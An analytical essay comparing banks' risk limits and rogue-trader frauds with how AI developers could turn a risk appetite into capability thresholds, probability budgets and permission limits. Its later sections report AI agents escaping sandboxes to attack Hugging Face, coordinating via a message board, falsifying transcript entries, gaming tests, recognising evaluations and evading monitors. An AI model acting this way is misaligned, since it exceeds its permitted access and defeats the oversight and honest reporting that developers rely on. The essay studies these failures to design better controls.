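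The averages by period help to reconcile the two sets of findings. The banks in Begley and colleagues' sample averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Their VaR was generally too high in calm years and too low in the crisis, so the average number of exceptions over the whole sample looks almost correct.

Slow models would produce this pattern without any dishonesty, but the penalties probably contribute. An honest bank has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year through bad luck alone. If it has plenty of capital, it may overstate its VaR to avoid the supervisor's questions. When capital becomes scarce, it has a reason to remove this margin or even understate its VaR. Low equity could therefore reduce reported risk at a bank that still overstates its VaR.

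A cautious VaR for the whole bank also doesn't rule out a false figure for one trader. AIB could have overstated the risk of every other desk and still missed Rusnak's positions, because his VaR calculation included trades that did not exist.

### Which remedies would have worked?

Independent pricing means staff outside the trading desk obtain market prices from a source the traders do not control. Allfirst's control staff failed to do this for exchange rates. Independent prices show when a trader has overvalued a real position, but not when he has invented one, so the bank also has to confirm each trade with the other party. For Rusnak's options, this would have required little more than some phone calls to Tokyo and Singapore.

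Gross limits make false hedges less useful, because an invented hedge uses up the limit instead of offsetting the real position. *Report pinpoints AIB failings* (CFO, 2002) notes that the Allfirst investigators recommended limits on position size and stress tests in addition to VaR. Gross limits would have been less effective at Barings, because Leeson's authorised business needed very large positions on both exchanges. The limit would have had to be high, and it would not have counted positions in a secret account.

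Cash is harder to falsify because someone outside the bank has to pay or receive it. If a trader's reported positions require $100 million of margin and the exchange demands $600 million, the reported positions are almost certainly wrong. Barings had the information to make this comparison. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* reports that Singapore's inspectors found that details of margin calls reached another part of the group every day.

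Allfirst noticed how much funding Rusnak used and began charging for it. His apparent revenue rose from $6.6 million to $13.6 million, but after funding costs the bank's trading income rose by only about $1.1 million. His managers told him to use less funding. He then raised $300 million by selling genuine options to other banks and concealed those debts with more false trades. A funding limit would have worked better if a breach had led the bank to inspect his positions as well as tell him to use less cash.

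Mandatory leave is a cheap way to expose frauds that need frequent attention. Rusnak had to replace his invented options about every month and entered false late trades on most days. Two weeks without access to the bank's systems, with a colleague managing his positions, would probably have exposed him, but Allfirst let him trade while on holiday. Leave helps only if somebody follows up on what it reveals. When Leeson was away, the Singapore exchange complained about the missing margin at Barings, and nobody else could explain it.

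Pay clawback is less likely to deter a trader who is already hiding a large loss. Rusnak already risked dismissal and prison, and recovering his bonuses for 1998 to 2000, about $329,000, would have covered less than 0.05% of the loss. Deferring bonuses could even make a trader more reluctant to admit a loss, because he would have several years' pay at stake. Clawback may do more to deter the first false entry, when the loss is small. The traders at NAB hid losses partly to protect their bonuses, according to the Irish Examiner's *"Weakness in control procedures at NAB" says PWC*. If the bank can also recover supervisors' bonuses, they have a personal reason to question unusual profits.

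Begley and colleagues suggest that when a bank chooses favourable models, the penalty should depend on how scarce its capital was when it under-reported risk. This addresses the incentive directly, but it could also take capital from a weak bank during a crisis. A supervisor could delay the charge until the bank had recovered, but the bank might then give it less weight because it comes later, as it does now.

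They also suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for other banks, to distinguish bad luck in the market from a flawed or manipulated model. Eight exceptions would be much more suspicious if other banks averaged one than if they averaged seven. The comparison would fail if most banks under-reported risk at the same time, which the economists' results suggest is most likely in a crisis. A supervisor could avoid that problem by running its own model on every bank's positions and asking for an explanation wherever a bank's VaR was much lower than the model's.

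## How could an AI developer turn a risk appetite into operational limits?

A company that trains the most capable AI models has layers comparable to a bank's. Its board approves a strategy, research teams train families of models, and product teams release them to customers. Copies of a model then work as agents, using tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. The worst harms would fall largely on people outside the company, for example in an attack on a power grid or a pandemic started with a model's help. A bank can state its risk appetite as the amount of its own money it is prepared to lose, but a developer has no equally obvious unit. The frameworks that developers have published start instead from what their models can do.

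### Capability thresholds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks share the idea of a capability threshold, an ability that would pose severe risk and so requires new safeguards. This threshold is closer to a trigger than to a limit. A desk at its VaR limit has to stop adding risk, but a developer can keep improving a model that crosses a capability threshold if it adds the safeguards.

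OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of model capability, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

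Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels, which trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). Tracked levels work much like a bank's advisory threshold set at 75% of a full limit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (systems that might sabotage the people relying on them), and for automated research. The research threshold is the most quantitative. Models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. If progress would normally multiply effective computing power by 9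 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

For each threshold, the policy lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt and stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to adopt the stronger ones on its own. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones continue, the world could become less safe. This is a reasonable argument about total risk, but the change leaves the company without an unconditional limit on the risk from its own models.

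According to the prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than its current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. Meeting the research threshold requires work on security and monitoring but does not by itself require Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new advanced models in November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

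### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code comes closer to what bank supervisors require than the developers' own frameworks do. Signatories commit to setting criteria in advance for which systemic risks they would accept, and to using those criteria when they decide whether to develop, release or use a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

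The criteria must include measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that fixing them early prevents a company from relaxing its standards just before a release. The company still decides how much risk to accept. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it must also leave a safety margin for gaps in its tests and for safeguards that users might get around. Before it puts a model on the market, it reports its analysis to the EU's AI Office (BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

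Capability tiers are hard to pass down a hierarchy because they cannot be added together, unlike the measures of loss that the Financial Stability Board asks banks to use. If one model is in the second tier for cyberattacks and another is in the first tier for biological weapons, the two tiers cannot be summed and compared with an overall limit.

### Does any developer publish the whole chain?

No developer appears to publish a numerical risk appetite together with the limits derived from it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that no developer explicitly set its risk tolerance, the paper's term for a level of risk that a company commits not to exceed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later gave one company a score of 16% for turning its tolerance into operational measures. The company had named tests that could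 warn of danger, but not the results that would lead it to act.

Newer documents still express risk appetite in words rather than numbers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". Developers may have private figures, but outsiders cannot check whether 20 risks, each described as low, are still low when combined.

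### From a tolerance to indicators

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies seemed to define what was too dangerous to release by capability rather than by a risk threshold. A risk threshold caps the estimated risk itself, for example the yearly chance of a given harm. A company can use one directly, by comparing a model's estimated risk with it, or indirectly, for example to decide where to set a capability threshold.

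Campos and colleagues set out how the indirect route could work. A developer first states its tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. It then builds a risk model, which breaks the path to harm into steps and estimates the probability of each. From this it derives two kinds of threshold:

- A key risk indicator stands for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks.
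- A key control indicator stands for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often users get past them.

When a model reaches a risk threshold, its safeguards have to meet the matching control threshold. If they can't, development stops until they can. In one hypothetical example, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, would need a specified level of security to keep the chance of it causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

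The difficult step is linking a test score to real-world harm. The paper suggests asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Results from a test built on those tasks would be easier to interpret than an ordinary benchmark score, though the experts' choice of tasks would still be a judgement. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods.

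They also argue that regulators should ideally set the tolerance, because society bears the risk. American aviation regulators, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A bank's board has more legitimacy in deciding how much of its shareholders' money to risk than a developer's board has in deciding how much risk the public should bear.

### Dividing 1 in 10,000

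Campos and colleagues describe a quantitative tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. It could also divide the budget among deployments. Suppose a board accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models cause one defined catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a large country's electricity for a week. The company has 20 deployments and gives each an equal share:

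1/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1/200,000

Let *A*ᵢ be the event that deployment *i* causes the catastrophe during the year. If every deployment stays within its share, then

P(*A*₁ or … or *A*₂₀) ≤ P(*A*₁) + … + P(*A*₂₀) ≤ 1/10,000

This holds whether or not the deployments' failures are related. A year in which two deployments cause the catastrophe counts towards both of their probabilities but is only one year with a catastrophe, so the sum can overstate the chance of at least one but never understate it. If no two deployments ever fail in the same year, the chance is exactly 1 in 10,000. If they fail independently, it is very slightly lower, and if they always fail together, it is 1 in 200,000.

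The developer gives up almost nothing by always assuming the worst about correlations between its deployments. Even if it knew that they were independent, it could raise each deployment's share only from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 199,990. It therefore needs no diversification credit, and no central estimate of correlation that might fail in a crisis. A bank would give up trading capacity by making the same assumption, because it adds up losses of different sizes.

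The developer could set higher limits for each deployment by claiming that all 20 would fail in the same years. Each could then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure without raising the total, but if the claim were wrong, the total could reach 1 in 500. Using the simple sum avoids relying on that claim.

The sum works only if each deployment's probability includes causes it shares with the others. Suppose all 20 deployments rely on one safeguard, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaw would give each deployment a 1 in 100 chance of causing the catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in 100,000 to each deployment's risk, which is twice that deployment's share. The developer would miss this if each product team assumed that the safeguard worked.

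Some catastrophes would also not come from any single deployment. A thief might steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or a model might cause harm before its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) notes the growing risks of internal development and testing. The developer needs to reserve separate shares of its risk appetite for these risks and for combinations of deployments that are dangerous only together.

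A developer that expects to launch more products should keep a reserve. If it gives each of its 20 existing deployments a limit of 1 in 250,000, they use 80% of the budget and leave room for five more. Equal shares are the simplest choice, but a company could allow more risk where it expects more benefit. Risks also add up across companies. If five developers each accept 1 in 10,000, the public may face a risk of up to 1 in 2,000, and only a regulator could cap that total.

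### Turning a share into a safeguard

A product team cannot follow an instruction to keep its risk below 1 in 200,000 until someone translates it into something the team controls. Let *n* be the number of serious attempts per year to use the deployment for the attack, *q* the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and *c* the chance that the model's help then leads to the catastrophe. The deployment stays within its share if

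*n* × *q* × *c* ≤ 1/200,000

With five attempts a year and a *c* of 1 in 1,000, the safeguards can let through at most one attempt in 1,000. If a more capable model raises *c* to 1 in 100, that limit falls to one in 10,000. The hacking test is the risk indicator because it is a proxy for *c*, and the failure rate *q* is the control indicator.

A developer has to tighten its safeguards when models become more capable, just as a bank tightens a trader's DV01 limit when markets become more volatile. Campos and colleagues doubt that developers can often tighten safeguards, because few exist against the worst risks. The developer may have to hold back the model's capabilities instead.

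Anthropic has published one relevant measure of control. It aimed to find at least as many ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system. But the measure compares two methods of finding weaknesses and does not give the failure rate that the formula needs.

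### Five levels of limits

The table shows a possible hierarchy. "Exists" means at least one developer has described the measure as part of its current practice or policy, and "proposed" means it would be new. Proposed figures come from the worked example.

| Level | Measured quantity | Owner | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board statement | Proposed: 1 in 10,000 chance a year of one catastrophe | Proposed: the board, within any ceiling set by a regulator | Proposed: no new deployments until the estimate falls below the ceiling |
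| Model family or product line | Exists: capability level. Proposed: a share of the ceiling | Exists: senior managers | Exists: safeguards before release or, at the highest level, during development |
| Training run or deployment | Exists: compliance with security requirements. Proposed: 1 in 200,000 chance a year | Proposed: one named manager for each | Exists: hold the work until it complies |
| Agent or user group | Exists: permitted tools, networks and functions. Proposed: a maximum number of tasks | Proposed: an access manager outside the product team | Proposed: suspend access until the manager has reviewed it |
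| Single permitted action | Exists: a classifier's verdict or a code review. Proposed: a list of actions that need approval | Exists: the reviewer of a code change. Proposed: an approver for other risky actions | Exists: block the action or alert staff |

OpenAI's treatment of Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, shows how some of these levels connect. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet them. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president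 of research and safety, as saying that staff could not continue until their training runs complied, so the requirements acted as a hard limit. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, which is a limit on a user group.

AI developers also have controls on single actions. Anthropic's August report covers code reviews and classifiers that block what a model is trying to do inside the company. OpenAI has a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That may be soon enough to stop a slow attack, but a bank would not call it a hard limit, because the alert comes after the activity.

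Ownership of risk is less clear than in a bank. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. Campos and colleagues would separate these roles, with a senior manager owning each risk and a chief risk officer challenging decisions but not making them. Anthropic does require higher approval for some decisions, somewhat as a bank does. If its case for proceeding relies heavily on the risk that other developers already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must both approve. Otherwise, they are told after the decision is made.

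### Probability budgets and limits on access, permissions and scale

A probability budget gives a developer's board a common unit for comparing a new coding agent with a biology tool, and the board can refuse one unless the company reduces the risk of the other. But no software can measure the probability of a catastrophe before each action, and it is doubtful that anyone can test the estimates at all. If one deployment carries out 10 million tasks a year, its share of the budget comes to 1 in 2 trillion per task.

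Software can enforce a limit on permissions directly. An agent without a network connection cannot attack a power grid through the internet, even if the developer has misjudged its intentions, unless it escapes its isolation, as some agents did in 2026. Like a bank's notional limits, such restrictions rely less on a model of risk, but a developer cannot add them up and compare the total with the board's ceiling.

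Access limits restrict who can use a model. If OpenAI offered a function to the general public, it might expect five serious attempts at misuse a year, compared with one in 20 years if it offered the function only to vetted security companies. With the more capable model above, the safeguards could then fail in one attempt in 100, instead of one in 10,000, for the same risk. This is a strong case for restricting dangerous functions, as long as the vetting works and nobody steals the weights. Anthropic's 2024 security plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), address theft by making access to weights temporary and requiring more than one person to authorise it.

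Limits on scale are most useful when each task adds a small chance of an accident, because halving the number of tasks then roughly halves the risk. These limits do much less against a determined attacker who needs to use the model only once, since a cap of 1,000 tasks a day still allows that one task.

For some actions, the sensible limit is zero. Anthropic does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and is considering a change to its policy to preserve human control (UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*). A developer could ban such unsupervised development without agreeing on the probability of harm. For actions it allows, it could use the risk budget to decide how much access each deployment gets, then enforce those limits through permissions. If a deployment's estimated risk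 later rises above its share of the budget, the manager in charge would have to withdraw tools or users until it is back within that share.

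## Which weaknesses of bank limits would an AI developer inherit?

To withdraw tools from a deployment when its risk grows, a manager needs a reliable estimate of that risk. In 2007, several banks had no such estimate for mortgage securities because they had no useful price history for them. AI developers now have a similar problem with models that are too capable for the existing tests.

### A measure outside its range

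METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. It could serve as a risk indicator, since a model that can work through a week-long task unaided could also carry out a longer attack. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the result depended mostly on how METR treated the model's cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

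The last column shows utilisation if a developer had set an invented limit of 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 28% |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 178% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Over 675% |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, compared with a factor of two between the estimates from JPMorgan's two VaR models.

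Part of the difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. The January version of the test, described by METR (2026), had 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in these times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

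METR still concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That judgement is reasonable, but it assumes that the new model resembles its predecessors, much as banks assumed that mortgage securities would behave like AAA corporate bonds.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known breach of limits on AI agents happened during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, running copies of both as agents in isolated test environments that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A bank would call this an active breach of a hard limit, because nobody had authorised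 the agents to leave the test environment.

OpenAI had earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected unusual scanning | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the software service | Took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses |
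| 7 July | Security fixes were in place | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet | No response until 19 July |

On 19 July, six days after the attack ended, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems. It began containing the agents the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. It acknowledges that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

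Like staff at Credit Suisse, OpenAI's staff had noticed a breach, but no rule forced them to stop the activity. If the 27 June alert had automatically suspended the test until someone outside the research team approved a restart, OpenAI would at least have had to investigate before the agents went further. Such a rule would suspend many harmless tests too, so a developer would have to restrict it to serious alerts, such as agents crossing a network boundary.

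The incident also involved an exposure that limits on product releases would have missed. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that drove most of the attack, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

### Copies of one model

A bank's desks can all lose money in the same crisis, but their traders are different people, whereas a developer may use one model in all its deployments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack started, more than 90% joined. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised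 the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

This is good evidence that copies of a model can fail together, but it does not show that all copies would. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that did were often working on impossible tasks, and they influenced one another. If a bank had 533 traders in one chat room, many of them might also do what the others did, though it would be surprising if so few held back.

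The probability budget in the previous section allows for shared failures when it counts the chance of at least one catastrophe, but not for the possibility that 20 deployments failing together cause much more harm than one. A developer could reduce that danger by using different models or by limiting how many copies can communicate. But different models may share training data and methods, and so have the same flaws.

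### Two safeguards with one weakness

Adding up the deployments' risks requires no diversification credit, but a developer can introduce one when it calculates the risk of a single deployment. Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past two safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of attacks. If the same attacks defeat both, they fail together 1% of the time. More generally, let *p* be each safeguard's failure rate and *r* the correlation between their failures. The chance that both fail is

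*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

The earlier example required safeguards that let through at most one attempt in 1,000.

| Correlation | Both fail | Multiple of the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 5 |
| 1 | 1% | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 is slightly too high. A developer can measure how correlated its safeguards' failures are for the attacks it knows about. In 10,000 varied test attacks, independent safeguards should both fail about once, compared with 11 times at a correlation of 0.1. But a determined attacker who has defeated one safeguard will keep looking for a way to defeat the other as well, so the correlation may well be higher in real attacks than in tests.

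Safeguards that share equipment can also fail together. OpenAI's agents ran in separate containers, but many of them used the same software service and login details. The agents used that service both to communicate with each other and to get out. OpenAI's report lists independence between security controls among its lessons, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection that should reduce reliance on any one of them. This is probably an improvement, but four layers that share a weakness could fail as easily as one. The developer therefore has to ask which single failure would disable several layers, much as a bank asks which scenario would hurt several desks.

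### Who stops under pressure?

Bank managers often relaxed limits when complying would have meant losing business. The closest parallel among AI developers is Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped that pledge, and Semafor reports that competition was part of the reason.

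As at Lehman, the people bound by a rule loosened it with competitors in mind. However, Anthropic announced its change publicly, and its policy page links to marked-up copies of the three revisions that followed by the end of May. Outsiders therefore have more information about Anthropic's rules than about banks' desk limits. It is harder for them to tell whether any model was close to a threshold that would have forced a pause.

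OpenAI, by contrast, stopped work several times in 2026. After the July incident, it suspended some research uses of its models, and it said tighter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI was responding partly to the attack and partly to concerns about Astra's hacking ability.

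In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted without internet access on 1 October, a date given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

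In June, OpenAI staff let a test continue after agents had compromised an internal service. In September, the company stopped training across its most capable models after what seems to have been a smaller breach. But by then it had faced weeks of public criticism, so the pause is weak evidence of what a developer would do without public scrutiny.

The training pauses were also short, so they show only that a developer will accept a delay of days or weeks. Anthropic's revision concerned an open-ended pause while competitors continued. A developer that would follow a rule for two weeks might not follow it for a year. Developers could make a long pause easier to sustain by agreeing on common thresholds, and a regulator could enforce a long pause without such an agreement.

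### Models that recognise a test

In a bank, the trader or the bank itself may understate risk. An AI developer also has to consider that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer measures a rate of 1%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, even though customers are no safer.

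METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but this does not establish that the awareness made the model behave better. METR was somewhat reassured because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI had noticed and reported it. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to hide them. Rusnak's apparent compliance with his VaR limit at Allfirst deserved the same suspicion.

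The July agents provide more direct evidence of false records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to fool an automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out larger falsifications, which would have been harder to find.

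Developers may also have reasons to report low risk, since a high estimate can delay a product. Apparently no one has studied AI developers in a way comparable to the work on banks' backtesting exceptions, and such a study would be hard to do because developers publish no similar series of predictions and outcomes. Outside evaluators help, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI required review and approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it noted that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

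### How many trials would a safety claim need?

A correct 99% daily VaR should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. A bank that has 20 knows within a year that something is wrong. The corresponding test for a catastrophe is impractical. If a deployment has a probability *p* of failure in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 200,000, a developer needs

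(1 − 1/200,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes about 600,000 trials without a single failure. In the earlier budget, the 1 in 200,000 was a yearly probability, so each trial is a year of operation. Twenty deployments would need 30,000 years.

One part of the estimate, how often attacks get past a safeguard, is much easier to test. If about 3,000 attacks all fail, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that the safeguard lets through fewer than one in 1,000. If one attack succeeds, the developer needs about 4,700 in total. But the attacks have to be independent and resemble those of real attackers. Three thousand rewordings of one request provide little more information than the original. The developer also has to run new tests for each new model or safeguard, as a bank does for a new VaR model.

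METR's experience suggests that even moderate reliability is hard to measure. It does not publish the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Companies in aviation and nuclear power make structured arguments for safety, known as safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as a goal but acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI is hard, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

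A bank cannot test its estimates of very rare losses either, but its daily results can expose a bad model before a disaster happens. A developer could do the same by predicting how often its agents will try to exceed their permissions and comparing the prediction with the actual number. If it expected five attempts per million tasks and found 50, it would know its estimate was wrong. The developer would still have to guess how often such attempts lead to a catastrophe.

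### Losses that capital cannot absorb

A bank that loses $100 million in a day can usually open the next morning because its capital absorbs the loss. Its risk appetite has a practical meaning because it can hold enough capital to cover the losses it is willing to accept. An AI developer could pay to repair a hacked company's systems, but no reserve would undo a pandemic. This difference between banks and AI developers is partly one of degree, since a large bank's failure also hurts people who never agreed to the risk.

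Temporary excesses can be harder to allow safely in AI than in banking. A desk that sells its excess bonds no longer bears their risk, but the danger from an AI deployment's excess can outlast the permission for it. Suppose a deployment whose share of the risk budget is 1/200,000 a year runs at twice that level for five days. The extra risk is 1/200,000 × 5/365, or about 1 in 15 million. That figure understates the danger if the excess consists of weaker security, because a thief could copy the model's weights during those five days and still have them afterward. An approver therefore has to ask whether the company can reverse what it is about to allow, as well as how long it will last.

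Banks can also add up different losses in dollars, but AI harms have no such common unit. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a blackout that kills 1,000 people, and the same chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million. Adding the probabilities gives a yearly chance of at most 1 in 5,000 that either happens, but treats the two events as equally bad. Counting expected deaths gives 0.1 a year for the blackout and 1,000 for the pandemic, so the blackout barely affects the total. Neither figure includes a loss of privacy or a government's loss of control over a military system.

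Separate ceilings for each kind of harm avoid this problem and are probably the better choice. Their drawback is that a developer can't safely use spare room under one ceiling to exceed another, whereas a bank might move a limit from currencies to bonds.

### The advantages of software

AI developers could well enforce limits better than banks do. A bank usually finds a VaR breach after the trade, whereas a developer can check an agent's action before it happens, block it and record it, without arguing with a trader whose bonus depends on the decision. A developer can also run the same model thousands of times in a controlled test, which no bank can do with a trader.

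OpenAI's recent results support part of this. In the September breach, its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. These are the company's own figures, and a replay is an easier test than a new attack because the designers already know what happened. Even so, detection within minutes is a large improvement on July.

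Investigators also had unusually good records. Wijk and colleagues could study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

But logging is not yet complete. In October, CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported that only an estimated 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The same pilot exercise found a way for agents to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not verified the fixes. When OpenAI had its own agents attack its research systems, they escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired those flaws too, and found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its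 monitors.

Software can therefore make a limit on permissions much stricter than a bank's VaR limit, provided the agent cannot change the software. An agent that can alter its own transcript has the advantage Leeson had when he controlled his own trading records. A developer should therefore keep the log on a system that agents cannot reach and have staff outside the research team compare it with a separate record, such as network traffic.
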